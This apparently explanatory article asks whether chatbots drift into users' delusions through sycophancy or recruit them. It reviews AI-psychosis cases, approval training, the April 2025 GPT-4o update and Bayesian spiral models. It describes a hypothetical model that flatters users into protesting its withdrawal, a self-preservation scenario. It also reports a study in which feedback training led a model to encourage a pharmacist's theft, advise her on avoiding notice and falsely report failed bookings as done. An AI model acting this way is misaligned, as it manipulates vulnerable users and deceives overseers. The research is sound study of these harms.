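# Do chatbots drift into delusion with their users, or recruit them?

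## What is the difference between drifting with a user and recruiting one?

In 2025, psychiatrists, journalists and families began to report cases of people who, after weeks of talking with a chatbot, held grandiose, mystical or paranoid beliefs that it had encouraged. Some of them wrote to politicians, built websites or campaigned for the chatbot's rights. The press called this "AI psychosis". The label is imprecise because most cases involve delusions without hallucinations or disordered thought, and because, as *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes, nobody has yet established that chatbots cause the condition.

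A chatbot drifts with a user when, trained to please, it agrees too readily and the user's confidence grows without anyone steering the conversation. It recruits a user when it has a goal of its own and influences the user until they act for it. Both can produce the same text, so telling them apart requires being clear about what each would involve.

### How training makes a chatbot agreeable

Every chatbot runs on a language model, a large neural network that developers train in two stages. First they train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of human writing. From this the model learns grammar, facts, and the ways people influence one another. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that novels and web pages contain plenty of manipulation, which a model can reproduce by imitation alone.

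The second stage is approval training, in which developers adjust the model to produce more of the replies that people, or a model imitating their judgements, rate highly. Usually, people score sample replies, and developers fit a second model to predict those scores, then adjust the chatbot until its replies get high predicted scores. Developers use the score as a proxy for usefulness, but it is misleading when people like a reply that does not serve them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of chatbots that sound authoritative even when they are wrong, possibly because raters prefer a confident tone.

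Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests, is another product of that gap. Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, explained in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that "models get rewarded for aligning with responses that people like". According to BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?*, researchers reported in *Science* that AI systems endorsed users' behaviour 49% more than people did.

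### What a delusional spiral looks like

A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user grows steadily more confident of a false belief while the chatbot keeps confirming it. Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes the typical course that Stanford researchers found in the transcripts of 19 users. The user brings up an unusual, grandiose or paranoid idea. The model affirms it, sometimes helps develop it, and adds affection and reassurance, without the pushback a friend or therapist would give. Jared Moore, who led the study, thinks this is less a matter of "the evil AI" than of badly calibrated social habits.

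The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard (2026), in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, describes one such course in a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. The man began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis and moved on to personal matters. Within eight weeks he believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would shield Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. He contacted several politicians before entering a psychiatric ward. Seven months after his discharge, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

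Nobody has a complete count of such cases. The largest collection belongs to the Human Line Project, a support organisation that Étienne Brisson, a Canadian, founded in March 2025 after his uncle was hospitalised. According to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026), the project had documented almost 300 cases by late 2025, and press reports had linked serious ones to at least 14 deaths and five wrongful-death lawsuits. In 2026 The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reported that the project had helped 357 people. By February 2026 OpenAI alone faced at least 11 suits for injury or wrongful death, according to The Telegraph India's *Message and a Bot*. By October OpenAI, Google and the companion-bot company Character.AI faced dozens between them, according to *Исследование* (2026), a Russian news report. Some of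 these suits concern suicides in which delusion may have played no part.

The totals also mix delusions with other kinds of harm. In September 2026, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues analysed 185 of the project's reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. According to TecnoAndroid's Italian article *ChatGPT gli diceva che non era pazzo*, the clinicians recognised delusions in 102 of the reports, and the chatbot went along with the ideas in about half the cases and contradicted them in only three. Chung and colleagues (2026) found that press coverage concentrates on the worst outcomes, which skews the picture further. Press coverage also cannot establish cause.

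Two figures give some idea of how common the problem is, though they measure different things. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, or 560,000 of 800 million, show signs of psychosis or mania in a given month, whatever the cause. Staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched patient records for mentions of AI and found 28 people whose condition a chatbot had worsened, or 0.013% of everyone who had received psychiatric care there. According to Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026), the chatbot amplified already distorted ideas in 18 of the 28 and set off symptoms in three who had previously been healthy. The search would have missed any patient whose notes did not mention AI.

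### Four questions that separate drift from recruitment

Undirected drift occurs when repeated validation changes a user's beliefs or conduct without the model aiming for that change. In recruitment, the model influences a person to act for a goal it holds beyond the current conversation. A company could instruct its chatbot to recruit people, but the dispute is about whether a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, might do so.

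Behaviour is goal-directed if it keeps tending towards the same outcome and switches to another method when one is blocked. A chess program's behaviour fits this definition whether or not the program is conscious, so saying that a model has a goal does not imply that it has an inner life.

One difference is whether the end point comes from the user or the model. In Østergaard's report, the young man's delusion drew on that spring's news and the chatbot consolidated the delusion, which is what drift would look like. A recruiting model would introduce the end point itself, perhaps late and in small steps. The origin can be hard to trace in a long conversation, because a user may pick up a phrase from the chatbot and repeat it a week later as a conviction.

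**Is the end point the same across users and conversations?** If chatbots drift with their users, people should end up with different delusions, depending on what each was already inclined to believe. Allan Brooks, who went through a spiral himself and now works for the Human Line Project, told The Hustle in *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* that he sees three kinds of delusion in the project's support group: mathematical, spiritual and persecutory. In the persecutory kind, the chatbot takes the user's side in whatever quarrel they are having, so the delusion varies from user to user, as expected from drift. But the most common delusion in the 185 reports was that the AI is conscious. A goal shared by the chatbots would explain why so many people arrived at this belief, but so would the fact that millions of people talk to copies of a single model trained on a single body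 of text.

**Does the model change its means when one fails?** *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) summarises the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention, in which an agent that intends an outcome looks for ways to reach it and tracks whether they are working. ChatGPT's behaviour with Brisson's uncle resembles this. When members of online groups contradicted him, he took their objections to ChatGPT, and it persuaded him that he was more special than they were. But he had plainly come for a rebuttal, and a model that only validates would also have given him one. Another exchange in the same case is harder to explain as validation. Brisson himself told the chatbot that it was breaking its own safety rules, expecting it to back down. It conceded that it only predicted the next word, then insisted that something alive was forming inside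 it. A model that simply agreed with the latest message would have backed down, though weeks of conversation with the uncle may have influenced the reply more than one sceptical message from his nephew.

**Does the outcome serve anything beyond the user's immediate approval?** A user who keeps chatting and rates the replies well supplies only approval. A petition or a website outlasts the conversation and could serve some further goal. But a user's action is weak evidence of recruitment on its own. The man who wrote to politicians about tariffs believed he was protecting Europe, and it is hard to see what a model would have gained.

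### One conversation, two models

Suppose a chatbot only validates its users. Daniel, a retired surveyor, tells it that he has noticed a pattern in the prime numbers, and it replies that the pattern is striking and that few people would have spotted it. Over ten evenings he grows surer and the replies grow warmer. When he wonders whether others ought to know, the chatbot answers that a simple website would help them find his work, so he builds one. Then his daughter, who teaches mathematics, tells him that the pattern is a familiar coincidence. If he goes back to the chatbot angry with her, it helps him write a response, and if he goes back deflated, it tells him that letting go of an idea takes courage. Either reply pleases him, and whether he keeps the website depends on his mood.

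In another version of this case, the model has a goal, which is to get people to protest against its developer's plan to withdraw it. Daniel sends the same first message and gets an identical reply, because flattery is as useful for getting a favour as for getting a high rating. The model also suggests a website in the same words, but this time it proposes including a page that asks the company to keep the present version running, since no other would have understood him. When his daughter discourages him, the model changes its approach. It says that perhaps the primes were a mistake but the friendship was not, and that an email to the company would take five minutes. With a widow who has never thought about prime numbers, it talks about her husband and then suggests the same email.

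The two models differ in what they would have done if the circumstances had changed. No one could tell which model Daniel had been talking to from a screenshot of the first evening or, at least until his daughter spoke up, from a count of flattering replies.

### Testing for intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention using that kind of comparison. An agent intends an outcome if, were the outcome guaranteed anyway, some other action would suit the agent just as well. Alice waters her plants so that they will grow, and if they were certain to grow regardless, she would stop watering them. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He does not intend to destroy the car, even if he foresees it, because he would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

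In symbols, write π for the policy the agent follows, π′ for an alternative and U for its total utility. The agent intends a set of outcomes Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y held as π would have made it],

and if no smaller set would satisfy the condition. The second clause keeps side-effects like the car out of the set. Steps on the way to a goal do count as intended, since an agent would skip any step that was going to happen by itself.

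Nobody can read a chatbot's utilities directly, so Ward and colleagues add a version that relies on behaviour. It guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system acts differently. They apply it to a video-game agent that had learned to run to the right-hand end of each level, where the coin always lay. The agent still ran to the end when researchers put the coin in front of it, which showed that it had not been trying to get the coin. In Daniel's case, the same test would put the protest page online before the conversation starts. The recruiting model then has no reason to ask him for the page, while the validating model carries on as before.

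Ward and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4, an OpenAI model, after instructing it to make the user say "banana". When asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but if the user suggested an apple, it approved and kept hinting. When told that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", it steered towards "monkey" first. So a model can pursue a goal over several replies and choose steps towards it. But the researchers supplied this goal, so the experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot would have one of its own.

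The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added that he already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably made the request look dangerous, but on a naive reading of the test, the refusal would show that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. One changed reply is therefore weak evidence of intent, and a convincing test would vary the circumstances many times and in many ways.

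### Whether manipulation requires intent

Much of the literature is about a related question, whether chatbots manipulate their users. Carroll and colleagues sort the possible definitions of manipulation by incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raised its reward in training. It has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Its influence is covert to the degree that people don't realise how it is trying to change them. Drift involves an incentive and often harm, and the user may not notice the pull towards agreement, but the system has no plan to change what the user believes. Recruitment requires such a plan, though it need not be covert. On Carroll and colleagues' view, a model that openly asked for help, and got it from someone who understood the request, would be persuading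 that person rather than manipulating them.

Carroll and colleagues see problems with defining manipulation either with or without intent. Nobody agrees on how to measure intent, but a definition that leaves it out would include systems that did something manipulative once, by accident, while trying out behaviours in training. Elsewhere, Carroll and colleagues use the cautious wording that a system acts "as if" it were pursuing an incentive. Ward and colleagues object that it is unclear what this means, and they offer their behavioural test as a replacement.

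Lawyers face a version of the same dispute. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, want the definition of manipulation to include intent because it separates purposeful manipulation from incidental manipulation. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) would instead let a court impute intent from the designers' intentions, the product's purpose or the foreseeable effect, much as negligence law does. That may well be enough to settle who should pay, and a company whose chatbot drifts with its users could be as liable as one whose chatbot recruits them. But imputed intent does not help predict what a model will do next. If developers stop rewarding agreement, they remove the cause of drift, whereas a model with a goal of its own would lose one means of pursuing it and could look for another.

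### Two cases in between

Some users are gameable, meaning that harmful replies can lead them to give good ratings. A model trained on approval might learn to recognise these users and feed their delusions to get high ratings, while staying sensible with everyone else. Such a model would be goal-directed, and by the reasoning of Ward and colleagues it would intend the delusion as a step towards the rating. This goes beyond the drift in the Bayesian model of Chandra and colleagues, where the chatbot validates each statement as it comes and has no goal of convincing anyone. But a model that exploits gameable users is still not recruiting them, because it seeks only their approval. The distinction is less clear if developers reward return visits over months, because the model's goal then extends beyond immediate approval.

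In the other case, no model needs to have an aim. Suppose a chatbot writes a striking passage with instructions to paste it into other chatbots and pass it on. Most such passages disappear, but the few that people like to copy spread. People make small changes as they copy, and the versions that spread best become more common, as happened with chain letters. The result can look like a campaign. This possibility is relevant to the Spiral Personas, chatbot characters of 2025 that claimed to have awakened. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) retells the researcher Adele Lopez's account, in which these characters recruited their users.

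| | Source of the end point | Same across users? | Changes means when one fails? | Serves more than approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected drift | Mostly the user | Only where users or training push the same way | No, it follows the user's current view | No |
| Exploiting gameable users | Whatever that user rewards | No | Yes, to win approval | No |
| Text that users copy | The text | Yes | Not within a conversation; weak versions die out | Yes, the text's own spread |
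| Recruitment by a model | The model | Yes, though the route varies | Yes | Yes, the model's goal |

Like recruitment, copied text is uniform and serves something beyond the user's approval, even when no model is aiming at anything. A hundred websites with the same message would therefore be weaker evidence of recruitment than a single conversation in which the user refused a request and the model found another way to make it, provided the model was asking for more than the user's approval.

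## How can training for approval produce delusional spirals without any aim?

Drift results from a series of ordinary steps. People who rate chatbot replies slightly prefer agreement, and training on their ratings makes the model agree habitually. In conversation, each confirmation leads the user to return with a stronger version of the belief. No step requires the model to favour one belief over another. Researchers have studied most of these steps separately, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

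### Do raters prefer agreement?

The usual explanation of sycophancy starts with people preferring agreeable replies when they score samples. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Preference Data to Personalization* by grading how far each reply agreed with the user in three public collections of human choices between replies. In the collection that the AI company Anthropic gathered from crowdworkers, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, an open platform where users vote on replies, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection from annotators in five countries. In all three, the most common result was that both replies agreed with the user equally.

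Much of this preference is harmless, because it is often strongest when the user is right and agreement is the correct reply. But when Chatbot Arena users made a mistaken claim about morality or a relationship, voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. On the same kind of claim, Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable reply. Raters' preferences therefore depend on who they are and what the company asks them to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a model rewarded for agreeing with many correct users could learn to agree with users in general, even when they are wrong.

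Developers also use language models as judges in place of people, and the judges' instructions can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained copies of a small model on the criteria for 20 values. On average, these copies agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for copies trained on criteria for the opposite values. The researchers had picked the 20 values because they expected this effect; among randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment is good evidence that the bias can arise this way, but weak evidence of how often it does.

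### How training enlarges a small preference

A slight preference among raters can have a large effect, because training pushes the model towards whatever scores highest instead of copying the raters' average taste. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In the idealised version of approval training that they analyse, each possible reply y to a message x becomes more or less likely according to its reward r:

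new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(β · r(x, y)).

The number β measures how strongly training favors replies with a higher reward, r. If the user's message contains a mistake, every reply either goes along with it or corrects it. Training multiplies the odds of going along by the average of exp(β · r) among replies that go along, divided by the same average among replies that correct the mistake.

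Suppose that before training for approval, a model would go along with a certain mistake one time in five, or odds of 1 to 4. If training triples those odds to 3 to 4, the model goes along 43% of the time. A model that was almost certain to correct the mistake would hardly change, because tripling very small odds still leaves them small. Sycophancy therefore grows most on questions where the model was already unsure.

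The reward is learned from raters' choices between pairs of replies, and only pairs in which one reply agrees with the user and the other corrects them can make it favour agreement or correction. Which one it favours depends on the average strength of preference across those pairs, measured in log-odds, rather than on how often raters choose agreement. If raters preferred agreement by 55% to 45% in nine pairs and correction by 99% to 1% in a tenth, the learned reward would favour correction. Raters who mildly prefer agreement but strongly reject it when it is dangerous could therefore keep a model honest.

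Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions to which the user had added a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model draft several replies and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of drafts rose, agreement with the error became more common on the questions where the reward models favored it and less common on the rest. These were quiz questions, though, and nobody has run the same test on the claims that come up in delusional spirals.

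Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the message rates the reply, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will take agreement with it for accuracy. A chatbot's thumbs-up button collects this kind of rating, and in April 2025 OpenAI began to train more heavily on those ratings.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model that ran in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. The company has given two accounts of what followed the release. In the first, a short one published on 29 April as *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it explained that it had been trying to improve the model's default personality and had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which made the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

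The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came three days later and describes the training. OpenAI scores replies with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and the weight of each signal shapes the resulting model. The April version combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

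The update then did well in most of its tests, including the automated evaluations and a comparison test in which a small group of users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy, although its researchers had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers who talked to the model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results than to these impressions.

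By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering users, the new version had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call" and said that it would test for sycophancy before future launches and treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch.

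In this episode, user approval shaped the model through the new reward signal and then determined whether it shipped, because the comparison test also measured whether users were pleased. Nobody at either stage wanted users to believe anything in particular. However, OpenAI's explanation is its own early assessment of several changes made together, and the company published no experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes.

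The update cannot explain delusional spirals in general, either. The Human Line Project had already existed for a month by then, and users of other versions of GPT-4o spiralled too. The episode is evidence that training for approval makes a model more agreeable, but it is weaker evidence that this agreement makes people deluded.

### A conversation as a calculation

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built their model to examine that second half by testing whether agreement alone could mislead a perfectly rational person. Their simulated user therefore has no mental illness or wishful thinking. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

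The conversation concerns one fact, H, which is either 0 or 1. In the example that Chandra and colleagues use, H = 1 means that vaccines are safe and H = 0 that they are dangerous. The truth is H = 1, but the user starts out undecided, at 50%. Each round then has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, H\*. She picks it at random in proportion to her current belief, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so seven times in ten.
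2. The bot privately looks at two pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The bot reports one piece of evidence. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever will most increase the user's belief in the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it is impartial and truthfully reports one of the two pieces at random.
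4. The user updates her belief and the next round begins.

Here π is the sycophancy rate, not a policy as in Ward and colleagues' definition of intention. Chandra and colleagues suggest that real models have rates between 50% and 70%, based on a benchmark by Fanous and colleagues. That range is rough. Batista and Griffiths (2026) report in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that in only 14.7% of cases in the same benchmark did models abandon a correct answer for a wrong one after the user disagreed.

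How the user updates depends on what she thinks of the bot. A naive user takes every report for an honest piece of evidence d and applies

new belief in H ∝ p(d | H) × old belief in H.

A report that suggests danger has a 3/5 chance of appearing if vaccines are dangerous and a 2/5 chance if they are safe, so each one multiplies her odds on danger by (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5. A report that suggests safety divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the two counts matters. If she starts at even odds, twelve more reports on one side than on the other bring her to 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, which is 99.2% confidence. Eleven more are just too few, because they bring her to only 98.9%.

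Chandra and colleagues call a conversation a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. The threshold represents when someone might act on the belief, such as by cancelling a vaccination. They ran 10,000 simulated conversations at each of eleven values of π, from 0 to 1.

### What happened to the simulated users

With an impartial bot, the naive user almost never spirals. She can still see a run of misleading headlines, but the odds against a surplus of twelve are about 130 to 1. Catastrophic spirals are already significantly more common when one reply in ten is sycophantic, and they happen in half of conversations when every reply is. In the other half, the user becomes equally sure of the truth, but her confidence is no better justified.

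Invented evidence, rather than flattery, could explain part of this. To separate the two, Chandra and colleagues simulated another bot that invented evidence just as often but at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also produced spirals, but fewer at every value of π above zero. Random falsehoods push the user in both directions and partly cancel out, while sycophantic ones push her further in the direction she already leans.

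They next tried two remedies. The first was to forbid the bot to invent anything, which is roughly what a company does when it makes a chatbot look up and cite its sources. The bot still chose which of its two true pieces of evidence to mention, so it could support a false belief by leaving out the evidence against it. Spirals became rarer, but their rate still rose with π, and the rise was again significant at one sycophantic reply in ten.

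The second remedy was to warn the user. A warned user knows that the bot may be sycophantic but not how often, so she estimates π along with H as the conversation goes on. Warnings helped far more than factuality did. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the chart of spiral rates runs to 1.5% for warned users and to 60% for naive users. Warned users were still at higher risk than they would be with an impartial bot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Their risk fell when π was 0.6 or higher, because constant flattery is easy to detect. A user who detected it stopped listening to the bot and remained undecided, without reaching the truth.

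Combining the remedies worked less well than warning the user alone. The warned user spiralled more often with the factual bot than with the one that made things up, probably because a biased selection of true headlines looks much like an honest one. Chandra and colleagues compare her to a judge in a well-known economic model, who knows exactly how the prosecutor selects evidence but still convicts more often than she would without him.

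The warned user is also unusually good at statistics. Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks both began to suspect their chatbots of flattery but kept spiralling. In experiments that Chandra and colleagues review, some people who noticed flattery became sceptical, while others accepted or even liked it.

### A bot with no side, and a bot with one

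Chandra and colleagues point out that their sycophantic bot has no "goal" of convincing the user of either answer. If a user who is 90% sure that vaccines are dangerous wonders aloud whether they might be safe, the bot immediately gives her evidence that they are. Her eventual certainty comes from the exchange, and the bot contains no representation of it.

Very little can tip such a user either way. The last column of this table is this reference's own calculation for a naive user and an always sycophantic bot.

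| Surplus of confirming replies | User's confidence | Chance of ending up certain of that side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 74% |
| 2 | 69% | 90% |
| 3 | 77% | 97% |

Chandra and colleagues attribute the final split to the opinion the user voices first. That opinion decides the outcome about three times in four. After the bot confirms it once, she is 60% sure of it, so she still voices the opposite opinion 40% of the time. The bot then confirms that one too, which returns her to where she began. Once one opinion has been confirmed three or four more times than the other, she hardly ever returns to that point.

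Unlike the sycophant, a bot with a fixed target always reports evidence that vaccines are dangerous, whatever the user says. Chandra and colleagues did not simulate such a bot, so the figures here are also this reference's own. Every naive user who starts undecided is 99% sure of the falsehood after 12 rounds. If only half of the replies are slanted and the rest are impartial, this takes about 30 rounds on average. The slanted replies outweigh the impartial ones on average as long as they make up more than one in six, because an impartial reply is right only three times in five and so moves the user only slightly towards the truth. Restricting the bot to true evidence slows the process but doesn't stop it. At least one of its two headlines will suggest danger 64% of the time, and if the bot always picks that headline, a naive user reaches 99% in about 43 rounds.

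The sycophantic bot therefore splits undecided users into two opposite camps, while the fixed-target bot brings them all to one belief. This is why one test of recruitment is whether different users end up believing the same thing. But users who already lean the same way can also do so without any bot promoting the belief. In the table, when every user starts out 69% sure of the same idea, a bot that only flatters makes nine in ten of them certain of it.

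The two bots also become harder to tell apart as the conversation goes on. Once a user is sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says little else, and a sycophant that always confirms her gives the same replies as a bot that aims to instill that belief. Their replies differ only when she expresses doubt, so a transcript is most informative at its beginning and when the user wavers. Warnings about flattery also offer limited protection. A warned user who voices an opinion and gets evidence against it will conclude that this reply, at least, was honest, which is a mistake if the bot has its own target.

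### The same effect in real people

Batista and Griffiths reached a similar result with a second Bayesian model and then tested it on people. In their model, the chatbot offers examples drawn as if the user's guess were correct, and the user takes them for a fair sample of the world. Each user becomes surer of their guess, but the average belief across many users does not change, because the chatbot confirms each guess in proportion to how often users already held it.

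Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people to play a guessing game with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The players saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to find the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule, rated their confidence and received another example. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might get 8, 10, 12 from a chatbot instructed to confirm the guess, and 2, 8, 14 from one instructed to disconfirm it. Other players got random even numbers or a chatbot with no instructions about which examples to choose.

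| What the chatbot did | Players who found the rule | Change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave random examples | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Gave disconfirming examples | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Gave confirming examples | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Behaved as it does by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot thus had much the same effect as one the researchers told to confirm every guess. Like the factual bot of Chandra and colleagues, the confirming chatbot told people nothing false, since its examples all obeyed the true rule, but it still left them surer of wrong answers.

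The size of the difference is somewhat uncertain because more players dropped out before the final confidence rating with the random examples (16.1%) than with the confirming ones (1.8%). The game also took about five minutes and players had nothing at stake, so it can't show whether a person would come to believe in a personal mission over eight weeks in the same way.

Batista and Griffiths also describe earlier work by Rathje and colleagues, in which short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people more certain and more extreme in their views. They also rated its replies as better and were more willing to use it again. If a company trains on such ratings, users misled by the chatbot's agreement will help make the next version more agreeable.

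### What the calculation leaves out

The Chandra model describes how a user's confidence rises, but not what the user does. The authors assume that a person who is 99% sure may act, but the bot in the model never proposes an action. The model can therefore explain how Daniel, the retired surveyor in the earlier example, became certain about his prime numbers, but not how he came to build a website.

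The content of the belief also stays the same. With only two possible answers, the user can become surer that vaccines are dangerous but cannot come to believe that she has been chosen to expose them. In real spirals, the belief usually grows along with the user's confidence, and the user returns with a larger claim for the chatbot to confirm.

The sycophancy rate π is also fixed, but real chatbots agree more with some people than with others. Across the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, inappropriate agreement averaged 34.2% when the user's message showed little openness to disagreement and 14.0% when it showed a lot. So a user who becomes more certain and stops inviting criticism may get even less of it. Whether approval training could teach a model to seek out susceptible users is a separate question.

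The simulated bot also has no memory from one round to the next, while a real one can draw on the whole conversation and sometimes on notes from earlier ones. Placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles described invented people, so the figures measure the models' sensitivity to such profiles rather than their behavior in daily use. OpenAI likewise reported that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

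A real chatbot also tends to stay consistent with what it has already said. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fitted a two-way feedback model to real chat logs and found that this consistency did more to sustain the delusion than either party's influence on the other.

Finally, the simulated bot never brings up a topic, and it has no more to say about one answer than about the other. Real models favour certain themes and may introduce them unprompted. This habit would push users towards the same beliefs, much as the fixed-target bot does, even if the model had no plan to convince anybody.

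### The psychiatric account

Psychiatrists' descriptions of the loop account for more of the person. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) compare it to the rare condition in their title, in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. Two of them work in British mental health clinics and have seen similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis and mania.

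On their account, the trouble comes from human and chatbot habits that combine badly. People give more weight to information that supports what they already think, reason their way towards comforting conclusions, and readily attribute feelings and intentions to things that talk. The chatbot agrees, adapts its manner to the conversation so far, and writes with the same fluent confidence whether it is right or wrong. The user therefore hears their own interpretation repeated by what seems to be a knowledgeable and sympathetic companion, and it sounds like an independent opinion.

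This adds the emotion that the Bayesian model lacks. As the user grows more confident in the belief under discussion, they also grow more confident that the chatbot understands them as nobody else does. As the attachment deepens, the user may see less of other people, who would have been the most likely to object. Mental illness can strengthen each part of the loop. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and socially anxious people may prefer a companion that can't reject them. Loneliness makes long conversations with a chatbot more likely.

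Dohnány and colleagues illustrated the loop with 300 simulated conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, one playing the user and the other the chatbot. The simulated user complained that colleagues had gone to lunch without inviting them and wondered if this was deliberate. A third copy rated each message for paranoia on a scale from 1 to 10. A higher rating for the chatbot's message predicted a higher rating for the user's next one (coefficient 0.37), and the user's influence on the chatbot was slightly stronger (0.45).

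The simulation is weak evidence about people because no person took part. The researchers also told the simulated users how paranoid to be and gave the chatbot one of six styles, some of which encouraged paranoia, so some escalation was built in. The simulation does show that a language model adopts a user's suspicion and expresses it back to them within ten turns. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative and say that nobody knows how common such loops are.

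Their account also includes chatbots' tendency to give way too easily when challenged, which should help some users. If a user begins to doubt a delusion and says so, the chatbot may agree with the doubt, just as it would have if Daniel had gone back deflated.

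## Can training for approval alone teach a model to single out susceptible users?

A model that encouraged harm only in gameable users, those who reward it with good ratings, would be one step closer to recruitment than a model that drifts with everyone, because its behaviour would depend on who could be influenced. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that approval training can produce such a model without anyone asking for it. They posted the first version, *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, in November 2024, more than five months before OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update.

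### Training on simulated thumbs

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already gone through safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. They then repeated a cycle until its ratings stopped rising:

1. The model replies to simulated users, played by other language models.
2. A language model that knows what the user wants rates each reply from 1 to 10.
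3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.

The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, uses separate examples of good and bad replies and doesn't need two replies to the same message. That suits thumbs ratings, since a user normally sees only one reply. Another model generated roughly 128,000 opening situations, enough that none was repeated.

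In one of the four settings, therapy talk, users described a temptation such as drinking, theft or violence and gave high ratings to replies that supported it, so the model learned to encourage users to give in. When a pharmacist with a gambling habit wondered about selling medicines from work to buy lottery tickets, the model praised the plan and advised her on how to avoid being noticed.

When helping with bookings, the model used a reservation tool that always failed, and the user could not see the error. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it ignored the failure or questioned whether the trip was a good idea.

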